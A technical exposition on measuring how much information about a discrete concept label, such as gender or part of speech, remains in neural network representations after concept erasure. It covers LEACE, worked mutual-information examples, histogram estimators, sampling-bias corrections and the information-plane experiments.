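# Estimating mutual information between continuous representations and discrete concept labels

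## What is measured after a concept has been erased

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for removing one chosen attribute of an input, such as the gender of the person a text describes, from a neural network's representations of that input. A representation, written X, is a vector of activations that the network computes from the input, often several hundred to several thousand numbers long. The attribute is the concept label, written Z, a discrete variable with K possible values, such as two genders in a set of biographies or 18 parts of speech for the words of a text. An eraser is a function that takes a representation and returns an edited one.

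A company that screens résumés may want to erase gender so that it plays no part in the result, an example given in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the case of hospitals that may want to share representations of chest X-rays without disclosing past treatment. Researchers also use erasure to test whether a model relies on a concept. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) removed part-of-speech information from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model, and its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing randomly chosen directions left the loss at 0.69, so the model evidently relied on part-of-speech information.

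All these uses depend on how much information about Z remains after the edit. The standard measure is the mutual information I(X;Z), which is how much seeing the representation reduces uncertainty about the label, on average. It is awkward to estimate because X is continuous, or nearly so, while Z is discrete, and most estimators are designed for two variables of the same kind. Chowdhury and colleagues considered the estimation so hard that they avoided it and used theoretical bounds instead.

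### What linear erasure guarantees

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, protects against linear predictors: those that compute a score b + Wx for each class from a representation x. Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average representation:

E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every label z.

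Convex losses include the usual training objectives, cross-entropy and squared error. An equivalent condition is that every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every class indicator.

If all classes have the same average representation, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, a predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the average prediction for that class. Because the predictor is linear, this average prediction is its prediction at the class's average representation. That prediction is the same for every class, so guessing it every time does at least as well. Conversely, if a constant guess is optimal under cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero, which forces the class averages to be equal.

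The eraser itself has a closed form:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

W is a whitening matrix (not the predictor's weights above), which rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened data covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the part of x that covaries with the label. Among all affine maps that equalise the class means, this one moves the representations least in mean squared distance.

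LEACE changes representations only slightly. To erase part of speech, which had 18 classes, it removed 17 dimensions from the representations of BERT, an older language model. An earlier method, iterative nullspace projection, removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than the majority-class baseline. On short biographies, LEACE reduced logistic regression to chance at predicting gender, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

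The guarantee holds on the sample from which the analyst computed the means and covariances, and He and colleagues point out that it does not automatically carry over to new samples. It also applies to the population as a whole and may not hold within subgroups. In their chest X-ray study, the presence of a chest tube remained detectable after LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis.

### Equal means, unequal spread

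Classes with equal means can still have different distributions. Suppose that after erasure one activation is uniform on [−1, 1] for class 0 and uniform on [−2, 2] for class 1, and that the two classes are equally frequent. Both means are zero, so logistic regression with unlimited data would assign class 1 a probability of one half at every value of the activation.

Yet any value beyond ±1 can only have come from class 1. The rule "class 0 inside [−1, 1], class 1 outside" is right 75% of the time. Even a single linear threshold is more accurate than guessing. Assigning values above 1 to class 1 and the rest to class 0 is right 62.5% of the time. This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. The values are still informative about the class because their variance differs, at 1/3 for class 0 and 4/3 for class 1.

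Real representations show the same pattern. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied LEACE to the middle layers of 13 language models for three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety), then trained a small nonlinear network to recover the label. Over these 39 settings, its accuracy averaged 18.6 percentage points above the majority-class baseline. When they also removed the leading directions in which the class covariances differed, the excess fell to 8.9 points, so roughly half of what this probe could exploit came from those covariance differences. The results varied by concept, and linear methods were already sufficient for sycophancy. The figures come from one probe and one training procedure, and a better probe might recover more.

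*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) places this in a general hierarchy. Linear predictors of the concept fail when the classes have equal means, and quadratic predictors fail when the classes also have equal covariances. More generally, polynomial predictors of degree n fail when all moments up to order n match. Every predictor fails only when the class distributions are identical.

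### Full erasure as zero mutual information

Full erasure requires the erased representation to have the same distribution in every class. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) states this requirement and equates it with I(X;Z) = 0 for the erased X. Chowdhury and colleagues define perfect erasure as zero mutual information, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) requires statistical independence. These conditions are equivalent because mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

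*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) argues that mapping the representations into a much richer feature space and equalising the class means there would guarantee independence from the concept only if the mapped data were approximately Gaussian. Otherwise, a further transformation can make the concept linearly predictable again.

Zero mutual information is a stricter standard for erasure than the failure of any particular predictor. Predictive V-information counts only the reduction in uncertainty that a restricted family of predictors can achieve, and is a lower bound on I(X;Z). In the two-uniforms example, the linear V-information is zero but the mutual information is positive. Belrose and colleagues note that a representation could in principle hold the label in encrypted form. I(X;Z) would then be large even though no feasible computation could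 extract the label. A positive I(X;Z) therefore shows that the representation and the label are dependent, but not how easily anyone could exploit that dependence.

### Three ways to write I(X;Z)

The most familiar form starts from the label. The label entropy H(Z) = −Σ P(z) ln P(z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone sees X. The conditional entropy H(Z|X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Then

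I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats.

In the example, H(Z) = ln 2 = 0.693 nats. A class 0 value always falls in the inner interval [−1, 1] and a class 1 value does so half the time, so P(inner) = ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4. Given an inner value, the probability of class 0 is ½ ÷ ¾ = 2/3, and the remaining uncertainty is −(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3) = 0.637 nats. An outer value leaves no uncertainty. Hence H(Z|X) = ¾ × 0.637 = 0.477 nats, and

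I(X;Z) = 0.693 − 0.477 = 0.216 nats, or 0.311 bits.

A second form of mutual information starts from the representation. Let p(x|z) be the density of X within class z and p(x) its density over all classes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a class from the whole is the average of ln[p(x|z)/p(x)] over that class. Mutual information is the mean of these divergences, with each class weighted by its frequency. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, points out that this is a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far several distributions differ. For the two uniforms, the divergences are 0.288 nats for class 0 and 0.144 for class 1, and their mean is again 0.216. This form shows the link with erasure, because mutual information is zero only if every class density equals the overall density.

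The third form drops the grouping by class and averages over individual samples:

I(X;Z) = average of ln[p(x|z)/p(x)] over all pairs (x, z).

The overall density in the example is 3/8 inside [−1, 1] and 1/8 outside it, so the log ratio takes just three values.

| Sample | Probability | Class density ÷ overall density | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 1/2 | (1/2) ÷ (3/8) = 4/3 | 0.288 |
| Class 1, inner value | 1/4 | (1/4) ÷ (3/8) = 2/3 | −0.405 |
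| Class 1, outer value | 1/4 | (1/4) ÷ (1/8) = 2 | 0.693 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.216. Inner values from class 1 contribute negative terms because they are more typical of class 0 than of class 1. Individual terms can be negative, but the true average cannot. An estimate of that average from a finite sample can be negative unless its formula prevents it. This third form is the most useful of the three for estimation. Ross uses it by estimating the two log densities at each sampled point from the distances to nearby points, then averaging the differences.

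### Bounds, and the effect of further processing

Mutual information lies between 0 and H(Z), the entropy of the label. The upper bound holds even for a representation with thousands of continuous coordinates, because no representation can remove more uncertainty about the label than H(Z). For two equally frequent classes, H(Z) is 0.693 nats, and the activation in the example carries 31% of that. H(Z) falls as one label becomes rare, so a value in nats is hard to interpret unless H(Z) is reported with it.

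Invertible transformations leave I(X;Z) unchanged. Rescaling an activation, rotating a whole representation or passing each coordinate through an exponential therefore does not change the true leakage, though many estimators will return a different number.

Other transformations can only lose information. This is the data processing inequality: for any function f,

I(f(X);Z) ≤ I(X;Z).

If f keeps only the sign of the example activation, no information about the class is left, because positive and negative values are equally common in both classes. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, leaves half the information, 0.108 nats. Squaring the activation loses none, because only its distance from zero was informative. After squaring, a linear predictor can use the information, because the mean is 1/3 in class 0 and 4/3 in class 1. A later layer of a network could perform such a step,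 so linear erasure at one layer does not ensure that later layers are free of even linearly usable information about the concept. Full erasure ensures that later layers contain no information about the concept, provided that everything they receive has passed through the erased representation.

The inequality holds only if f depends on X alone. Chowdhury and colleagues meet this condition because their eraser has no access to the label. Quirke and Belrose's quadratic eraser, QLEACE, violates it by applying a different transformation to each class to equalise means and covariances. Image pixels lie within a fixed box, and these transformations turn that box into a differently shaped region for each class, which adds information about the label. On the CIFAR-10 image set, two modern architectures learned to use this kind of information after about 16 passes through the data and ended with a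 lower loss than on unedited images. Since an eraser that uses the true label can add leakage, a rise in the estimate after erasure is not necessarily an estimation error.

### Why separately estimated entropies do not add up

The mutual information between two discrete variables is I(X;Z) = H(X) + H(Z) − H(X,Z). The same identity holds for two continuous variables with a joint density, with ordinary entropy replaced by differential entropy, h(X) = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx. Many estimators therefore estimate the three entropies and combine them.

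Differential entropy depends on the units in which the activations are measured. In the example, h(X) is 1.2555 nats and the average differential entropy within a class is 1.0397 nats. Their difference, 0.2158 nats, is the correct mutual information. Dividing all activations by 10 lowers both entropies by 2.3026 nats, making them negative, but leaves the difference unchanged. Estimating the two entropies separately introduces errors that may not cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

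Estimating mutual information from three entropies can fail when one variable is discrete and the other is continuous. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures*, work through the case in which the entropies are estimated from nearest-neighbour distances. Each entropy estimate contains the logarithm of the distance from a sample to its k-th nearest neighbour. Many samples share the same label, so for the label variable this distance is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The other two terms are finite, so the estimated mutual information is minus infinity.

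An analyst can avoid this by treating the label as discrete and using h(X) minus the average within-class entropy, as in the calculation above. This requires X to have a density. ReLU activations do not have one, because they equal exactly zero with positive probability (an atom) and are spread continuously elsewhere. Neither the sum that defines ordinary entropy nor the integral that defines differential entropy applies to such a variable.

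Mutual information remains well defined. Its general definition compares the joint distribution of X and Z with the distribution the pair would have if X and Z were independent but kept their individual distributions. For a small neighbourhood around a pair (x, z), consider the ratio of its probability under the joint distribution to its probability under the independent one. As the neighbourhood shrinks, this ratio approaches the Radon–Nikodym derivative at that pair, and I(X;Z) is the average of the derivative's logarithm. At an atom, the derivative is a ratio of probabilities. Where X has a density, it is p(x|z)/p(x), the ratio in the third form above. The definition doesn't require separate entropies, and the derivative always exists because Z is discrete.

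Gao and colleagues also recall a classical result that connects this definition with rounding. If the continuous values are grouped into a finite number of cells, the discrete mutual information between cells and labels cannot exceed the true value, by the data processing inequality. The least upper bound over all possible choices of cells is exactly I(X;Z). For any distribution, some choice of cells therefore gives a value close to I(X;Z), but the result does not show how to find those cells from a finite sample.

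### The true value, the rounded value and the estimate

Three numbers are easily confused when someone reports the leakage of an erased representation. One is the true I(X;Z). Another is I(Q(X);Z), where Q is a rounding rule that sorts activations into bins; this too is a property of the underlying distributions, and obtaining it exactly would take unlimited data. The third is the leakage estimate that a particular method returns from N samples. The total error splits accordingly:

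estimate − I(X;Z) = [estimate − I(Q(X);Z)] + [I(Q(X);Z) − I(X;Z)].

The second bracket is the change in mutual information caused by rounding, which is never positive. In the example, rounding to four bins of width 1 with edges at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 loses no information, because the class densities are constant within each bin. Rounding to two bins that meet at zero loses all 0.216 nats. Rounding by the analyst can therefore hide leakage but not create it. If the network or its number format does the rounding, the rounded activation is the representation, so its mutual information with the label is the true value.

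The first bracket is sampling error, which can have either sign. Counting samples in many small bins tends to push it upward. Ross describes the extreme case of one sample per bin. Each bin then contains a single label, so the label seems perfectly predictable and the estimate equals the label entropy, whatever the representation contains. In the example, the estimate would be 0.693 nats when the true value is 0.216, and it would still be 0.693 nats for a perfectly erased activation. If a single bin holds all the samples, the estimate is zero.

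Methods that do not use bins have no Q, but their error divides in a similar way. A nearest-neighbour method treats the density as constant within a small neighbourhood, which blurs the distribution much as a bin does, and it counts a limited number of samples there. In both kinds of method, smaller cells or neighbourhoods reduce the blurring but leave fewer samples in each, so reducing one error increases the other. The two errors can also cancel, so an accurate estimate on one activation is weak evidence that the same settings will suit the next.

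## Counting samples in bins along one activation

The simplest way to estimate leakage is to take one activation at a time and divide its range into bins. All values in a bin count as the same, so the activation becomes a discrete variable like the label, and the analyst can estimate their mutual information by counting samples.

### The histogram estimator

Suppose that N samples each have an activation value and one of K labels. The estimator has four steps:

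1. Choose B bins that together cover the activation's range.
2. For each bin b and label z, count the samples n(b,z) that fall in that bin and have that label. Each pair of a bin and a label is a joint cell.
3. Add up these counts to get n(b), the number of samples in each bin, and n(z), the number with each label.
4. Put the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information in place of the true probabilities:

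Î = Σ (n(b,z)/N) × ln[ N × n(b,z) / (n(b) × n(z)) ]

The sum runs over all joint cells, and empty cells contribute nothing. The result is a plug-in estimate, and it is never negative.

Take the activation from the earlier example, uniform on [−1, 1] in class 0 and on [−2, 2] in class 1. Suppose that 200 samples happen to fall into four bins of width 1 in exactly the expected proportions:

| | −2 to −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
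|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Class 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Each occupied class 0 cell adds (50/200) × ln[200 × 50 / (75 × 100)] = 0.072 nats. Each outer class 1 cell adds 0.087 and each inner one subtracts 0.051. The total is 0.216 nats, the true value.

Two common choices are equal-width and equal-count bins. *A primer on information theory, with applications to neuroscience* (2013) describes equal-width bins, which divide the range into m intervals of the same size, where the analyst chooses m. Ross used equal-count bins, whose widths vary so that each holds the same number of samples. Equal-width bins have the same resolution everywhere, but some may be almost empty. Equal-count bins are narrow where samples are dense and wide in the tails. The wide tail bins can be a drawback after mean-matching erasure, because a difference in spread between the classes shows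 up largely in the tails.

### What the edges do when data are unlimited

With unlimited data the counts match the true probabilities, and the only remaining error comes from the bins themselves. For the two-uniforms activation, whose true value is 0.216 nats, the binned information is as follows:

| Number of bins | Equal-width bins on [−2, 2] | Equal-count bins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.028 |
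| 4 | 0.216 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.144 | 0.119 |
| 8 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

No entry exceeds the true value, as the data processing inequality requires. Yet the values in the equal-width column fall when the number of bins rises from four to five, and again from five to six. The class densities change only at −1 and 1, so a set of bins keeps all the information if it has edges at those two points. Four equal-width bins have those edges, but with five, the bin from 0.4 to 1.2 mixes values below 1, which are more likely under class 0, with values above 1, which occur only in class 1.

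Adding bins is certain to preserve information only if the new bins subdivide the old ones. Eight equal-width bins subdivide four, so they preserve at least as much information, but five do not and can preserve less. The loss shrinks as bins become narrower, because the bins that straddle −1 and 1 hold fewer samples. Forty equal-width bins have edges at both points and lose no information, while 41 bins give 0.210 nats.

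In this example, two bins that meet at zero record only the sign of the activation and lose all the information about the label, while moving the edge to 1 recovers 0.096 nats. The same loss occurs whenever the class distributions are symmetric about a shared mean and the analyst splits the activation at that mean. Mean-matching erasure gives the classes a shared mean but often leaves a difference in spread, so recording only whether an activation is above or below its average is a poor check on such an eraser.

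Binning can only lose information, so *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) treats the mutual information computed from binned values as a lower bound on the true mutual information and makes the bins finer as the sample grows. The plug-in estimate converges to the true value only if the number of joint cells grows more slowly than the number of samples. The argument also requires the analyst to fix the bins without looking at the samples being counted.

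### Why small samples inflate the estimate

A finite sample introduces a second error, usually of the opposite sign. Even if activation and label are independent, chance makes the label proportions vary a little from bin to bin, and the plug-in formula counts all of this variation as information.

The size of this error depends on the errors in three entropy estimates. Paninski shows that a plug-in entropy equals the true entropy, plus a term that averages to zero, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities. The divergence is never negative, so plug-in entropies are too low on average. When the number of samples N is large, the average shortfall for a variable with m possible values is about (m − 1)/(2N) nats.

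Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, applies this to each part of I(X;Z) = H(X) + H(Z) − H(X,Z). The shortfalls in the first two entropies lower the estimate, and the shortfall in the joint entropy raises it. With B bins, K labels and C joint cells that samples can occupy,

average error ≈ [(C − 1) − (B − 1) − (K − 1)] / (2N) = (C − B − K + 1) / (2N) nats.

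If every label can occur in every bin, C is B × K and the error is (B − 1)(K − 1)/(2N). The version with C, which allows for impossible cells, comes from *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures* (Panzeri and Treves, 1996), a paper about how much information a neuron's firing carries about a stimulus.

With 200 samples of the two-uniforms activation and 40 equal-width bins, class 1 can occupy all 40 bins and class 0 only the middle 20, so C = 60 and the error is (60 − 40 − 2 + 1)/400 = 0.0475 nats. If an eraser makes both classes uniform on [−2, 2], no class information leaks, but both classes can occupy all 40 bins, so C rises to 80 and the error rises to 39/400 = 0.0975 nats.

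The error doubles after erasure, although the sample and the bins are the same, so subtracting the estimate after erasure from the estimate before does not cancel it. The estimates average about 0.263 nats before erasure and 0.0975 nats after, a fall of 0.166 nats, when the true fall is 0.216 nats. The eraser would look less effective than it is, and perfectly erased activations would seem to retain almost 0.1 nats of information about the concept.

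These figures use only the leading term of the error, which is slightly smaller than the full error at five samples per bin. Averaging over all possible tables of counts gives an error of 0.054 nats before erasure and 0.116 nats after.

Neuroscientists face the same problem. *Inhibition does not affect the timing code for vocalizations*, an analysis of recordings from the mouse midbrain, notes that comparing two estimates usually removes some of the error, because their errors tend to be correlated. This no longer helps when the number of response classes differs between the two. In simulations, *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* found a larger upward error when there was less information, and a successful eraser lowers the information in an activation.

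The error can also be negative. Paninski points out that C may be as small as the larger of B and K. If every bin contains only one class, then C = B and the formula gives −(K − 1)/(2N). The activation then identifies the label completely, so the estimate equals the plug-in label entropy, which is slightly too low. Binning therefore slightly underestimates the information in an activation that separates the classes perfectly before erasure, and overestimates it for the same activation after perfect erasure.

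### Telling a small leak from none

If the activation and label are independent and the sample is large, 2N times the plug-in estimate in nats approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (B − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom, by Wilks' theorem. That distribution's mean is (B − 1)(K − 1), which agrees with the error formula.

Bâ checked this by simulating two independent binary variables, drawing 2,000 samples at each of several sample sizes. The theoretical mean of 2N × Î is 1, and the simulated mean was 1.05 with N = 50 observations and 1.00 with N = 500.

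The theorem gives a threshold for judging whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce. With two labels, 40 bins and 200 samples, the test has 39 degrees of freedom and the 5% threshold is 54.6/400 = 0.136 nats. With four bins, it has three degrees of freedom and the threshold falls to 0.020 nats. An estimate of 0.1 nats is therefore consistent with chance if there are 40 bins, but strong evidence of leakage if there are four.

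The chi-squared approximation needs enough samples in each cell. With 40 bins and 200 samples, each cell holds only 2.5 on average. When nothing leaks, the exact average error is 0.116 nats, so 2N × Î has a mean of about 46. This is well above the 39 that the approximation predicts, so the test would report leakage too often.

### Corrections and where they fail

Since the leading error has a simple formula, an analyst can subtract it. The Miller–Madow correction adds (m̂ − 1)/(2N) to a plug-in entropy, where m̂ is the number of values that occur in the sample. Applying it to all three entropies subtracts (C − B − K + 1)/(2N) from the mutual information, where C and B now count only occupied cells and bins.

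Correction matters most when the true value is small, as it should be after erasure. In Bâ's example, drivers' age class (three values) and the severity of their insurance claims (four values) have a true mutual information of 0.0097 nats. With 100 observations, the average error is 0.03 nats, about three times the true value. Subtracting this error does not make the test for independence more sensitive, because the threshold has to move by the same amount.

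Bâ recommends the corrected estimate for samples of up to 200 and accepts either version from 500 onwards. That advice holds for a table with 12 cells but not for finer bins. With 40 bins, two labels and 500 samples, the uncorrected estimate still has an error of 0.039 nats when the activation carries no information about the label, and reducing that error to 0.01 takes about 1,950 samples.

C is harder to determine. Panzeri and Treves explain that counting every conceivable cell subtracts too much if some labels never occur in some bins. Counting only the occupied cells subtracts too little, because more data would have filled others. In the two-uniforms example, assuming that all 80 cells are possible means subtracting 0.0975 nats when the leading error is 0.0475. Subtracting an estimate made with shuffled labels also removes too much, because shuffling puts class 0 labels in the outer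 bins. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) replaces (B − 1)(K − 1) with a smaller effective number of degrees of freedom when some joint cells are empty.

Panzeri and Treves proposed a Bayesian count of the possible bins for each label. They estimate this count by finding the number of possible bins for which the expected number of occupied bins matches the number observed in the sample. They tested the method on simulated neurons, with 16 stimuli as labels and 16 bins, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. Uncorrected estimates needed 256 samples per label before their upward error was as small as the few per cent of information lost to binning. Subtracting a shuffled estimate reached similar accuracy with about 100 samples per label, and the Bayesian count with about 16, or one per bin. Correcting with a count of all bins, or of only the occupied ones, was not much better than shuffling,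 or even than no correction.

Another simulation, reported in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, was less favourable. The Panzeri–Treves correction became accurate at about three samples per label for each response bin, compared with about 100 for the plain plug-in estimate. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger remark in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004) that the first correction term is often insufficient.

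Corrections of this kind fail when the sample is spread over too many bins. Paninski analysed the case in which the number of bins grows in proportion to the number of samples. The plug-in entropy estimate then stays biased however large the sample becomes, although its variance goes to zero. With far more bins than samples, Miller–Madow recovers only half a nat of the missing entropy, and the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each sample left out in turn, recovers one nat. Standard confidence intervals do not account for this bias because they measure only the variance.

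*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows how this happens in trained networks. It counts samples in the same way, but its cells are the regions of input space where a ReLU network is linear, rather than bins along one activation. The study compared settings by occupancy, the number of occupied regions divided by the number of samples. The figures below are averages over many networks and layers, converted to nats.

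| | Occupancy below 0.05 | Occupancy above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | 0.997 | 1.792 |
| After Miller–Madow correction | 0.918 | −0.799 |
| Spread of the plug-in estimate across training runs | 0.103 | 0.017 |

In the sparse settings, the correction was larger than the estimate, so the corrected values were negative, which is impossible for mutual information. The plug-in estimate also varied least between runs in the settings where it was least accurate, so close agreement between runs is not evidence of accuracy.

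The negative values arise because the study counted cells by multiplying the number of occupied regions by the number of labels, as if every label could occur in every region. With one sample per region and ten labels, that subtracts almost 4.5 nats from an estimate that cannot exceed 2.3. Counting only occupied joint cells also fails, but less visibly. With one sample per region, there are N occupied joint cells and N occupied regions, so the two counts cancel and the estimate stays at about the label entropy. Estimates from three more elaborate corrections in the same study also stayed within 0.05 nats of the label entropy when occupancy exceeded 0.9.

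A poor correction can reverse a comparison between networks. When the study binned the units of a layer jointly, the uncorrected estimates for 15 image-classifying networks correlated positively with its region-based estimate at every setting from 2 to 30 bins per unit. With the correction, the correlation fell from 0.88 at 2 bins to −0.89 at 30.

### Activations that merely shrink

Multiplying an activation by a nonzero constant leaves its true mutual information with the label unchanged, but it can greatly change the estimate from a histogram with fixed edges. For the two-uniforms activation with four bins of width 1 and unlimited data, an eraser that only multiplies the activation by 0.75 reduces the binned information from 0.216 to 0.132 nats. If the eraser halves the activation instead, class 1 lies entirely within [−1, 1], only the edge at zero still divides the data, and the binned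 information is zero. The leak appears to be gone, although doubling the activation would restore its original values exactly.

Finer bins reduce this effect but do not remove it. With 40 bins of width 0.1, halving the activation loses no information about the concept, because bin edges still fall where the densities change. But the values now occupy 20 bins instead of 40, so with 200 samples the leading error falls from 0.0475 to 0.0225 nats, and the estimate drops by 0.025 nats.

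This problem is likely to arise in practice, because linear erasure tends to shrink activations. The LEACE formula can reduce an activation's variance but never increase it on the data used to fit the eraser. The activations that were most closely tied to the concept are affected most, and these are the ones for which researchers would most like to see a low estimate after erasure.

One remedy is to refit the bin edges to the activations after erasure. The baseline in *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* spaces its bins evenly over [−c, c], where c is the largest absolute activation in the layer. Rescaling the whole layer then has no effect on the estimate, but the bin edges depend on one extreme value. In the four-bin example, a single activation of 4 stretches the range to [−4, 4] and moves the edges to −2, 0 and 2. The estimate then loses all the information except what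 that one sample contributes. Because all units in the layer share c, shrinking one unit while the others keep their range still lowers that unit's resolution.

Equal-count bins avoid both problems. They depend only on the order of the values, so any strictly increasing transformation of an activation leaves every sample in the same bin and the estimate unchanged. An outlier widens only the first or last bin.

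Either kind of refitting changes the bin edges after erasure, and the new edges may cause part of any change in the estimate. They are a less plausible explanation if the change persists across several bin counts and both kinds of bin. Reporting the number of occupied bins and joint cells next to each estimate lets readers work out how much of the change sampling error could explain.

### Ross's test of bin occupancy

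The main choice with equal-count bins is the number of samples per bin, and Ross tested whether one value suits different data. The test used a discrete variable with three labels and a continuous variable whose density for each label was either a square wave or a Gaussian. The true mutual information was known in both cases. Ross drew 100 data sets of 400 samples and 100 of 10,000 from each distribution, and computed the plug-in estimate for every possible number of samples per bin.

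The estimates were too high with small bins and too low with large ones. For data sets of 10,000 samples, the best bin size was about 100 samples (roughly 100 bins) for the square-wave data and about 600 samples (roughly 17 bins) for the Gaussian data. Both kinds of data set had the same size and label frequencies, so an analyst could not have used either property to choose between these bin sizes. The 400-sample sets gave roughly the same result.

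The shapes of the densities probably explain the gap. A square-wave density jumps, and a bin that straddles a jump mixes regions with quite different label proportions, so the information lost is roughly proportional to bin width. A smooth density changes little within a bin, and the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the width. Bins can therefore be much wider for Gaussian data, which reduces sampling error.

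With equal-count bins, the sampling error depends mainly on the number of samples per bin, n. If all K labels can occur in every bin, the leading error is about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. For three labels, it is about 0.01 nats at 100 samples per bin and 0.002 at 600. For two labels, keeping the error below 0.01 nats requires about 50 samples per bin.

At each extreme of Ross's curves, only one of the two errors remains. A single bin gives an estimate of zero, and one sample per bin gives the label entropy, about 0.92 nats for the label frequencies in Ross's large data sets. That value is correct only if the classes do not overlap.

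Ross's best occupancy lies between these extremes, near the point where the two errors cancel. A perfectly erased activation has no information to lose, so inflation is the only error and a single bin is best. An occupancy tuned before erasure may therefore be wrong afterwards.

Ross concluded that no number of samples per bin made binning more accurate than a nearest-neighbour estimator for both kinds of data. That comparison used binning without a bias correction, so the result applies to the plain plug-in method. A correction would have removed much of the overestimate at moderate numbers of samples per bin and made narrower bins usable.

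For corrected estimates, Panzeri and Treves suggest using about as many bins as there are samples per label, which is roughly the limit at which their correction works. Alternatively, an analyst can increase the number of bins until the corrected estimate stops changing much. Panzeri and Treves also treat the number of labels as the smallest number of bins that might lose no information, provided that the bins suit the data. For a binary concept, that minimum is two, but two equal-width bins capture none of the leakage in the two-uniforms example.

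### Bins that adapt to the data or to the labels

Equal-count binning is a simple form of adaptive binning, in which the samples determine the bin edges. Other adaptive schemes keep splitting the range where the data seem to justify it. Adaptive bins are narrower where samples are dense, which suits activations with long tails, but they lack the guarantee that Paninski obtained by fixing the bins in advance.

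Gao and colleagues tested a fixed and an adaptive partitioning method in simulations, measuring mean squared error over 250 trials. On a mixture of a Gaussian pair and a few repeated points, neither method's error fell as the sample grew, because both round every sample and more data does not remove the rounding error. In another test, on a continuous variable and a count that depended on it, adaptive partitioning did about as well as Gao and colleagues' own estimator, but it did worse than that estimator when 15% of the counts were replaced by zeros. The adaptive method works only when both variables are one-dimensional.

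Repeated values cause a problem for equal-count bins. A ReLU activation may be exactly zero for half of the samples, and no bin edge can separate equal values. Software that assigns samples to bins by rank will still split them, often by their order in the file. Suppose an activation is zero for all 200 samples, and the file lists the 100 samples of class 0 before the 100 of class 1. With four bins of 50 samples, each bin then contains only one class, and the estimate is 0.693 nats even though the activation carries no information. Keeping equal values in the same bin prevents this but makes the bin counts unequal.

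Supervised binning uses the labels to choose the edges that maximize the estimate. In the two-uniforms example, it would ideally find −1 and 1. Those edges define three bins that keep all 0.216 nats. If the analyst had fixed them in advance, the leading sampling error would be zero, because C = 4, B = 3 and K = 2 give C − B − K + 1 = 0. No equal-width scheme does as well with so few bins.

Choosing bin edges using the labels also picks up patterns that are due to chance. If 200 samples are split evenly between two classes and the activation is independent of the label, sorting them by activation produces on average 101 runs of consecutive samples with the same label. A supervised method with no limit on the number of edges can give each run its own bin, which raises the estimate to the full label entropy of 0.693 nats. Limiting the number of edges reduces the inflation, but the correction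 formulas still understate it because they assume that the edges do not depend on the labels.

The analyst can solve this by splitting the sample, choosing the bin edges on one part and counting on the other, so that the edges don't depend on the counted samples. The binned information is then a lower bound on the true value again, and the usual corrections and the chi-squared test apply. However, splitting leaves fewer samples for counting, and using half of them to choose the edges doubles the sampling error for a given set of bins.

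## Binning a whole layer: the information-plane experiments

A representation's information about a concept may lie in combinations of activations. An analyst can capture these combinations by binning every unit in a layer and treating the resulting list of bins as one discrete symbol. The largest practical test of this method came between 2017 and 2021, in a dispute over whether neural networks "compress" their inputs as they learn. The researchers were studying training rather than erasure, but they met most of the problems of estimating concept leakage from a whole layer.

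The information-plane experiments tracked two quantities for each layer. Input information is the mutual information between the network's input and the layer's activations X. Label information is I(X;Z), where Z is the label the network is learning to predict. Plotting one against the other gives the information plane, in which each layer traces a path as training proceeds.

### The original experiment

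Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The units used tanh, a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Each input was a string of 12 bits, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns, and the label was binary. They measured each layer in three steps:

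1. Divide the range of every unit into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1.
2. For each input, write down the bin that each unit falls in. A five-unit layer gives a list of five bin numbers.
3. Treat each distinct list as one value of a discrete variable, and compute its mutual information with the input and with the label.

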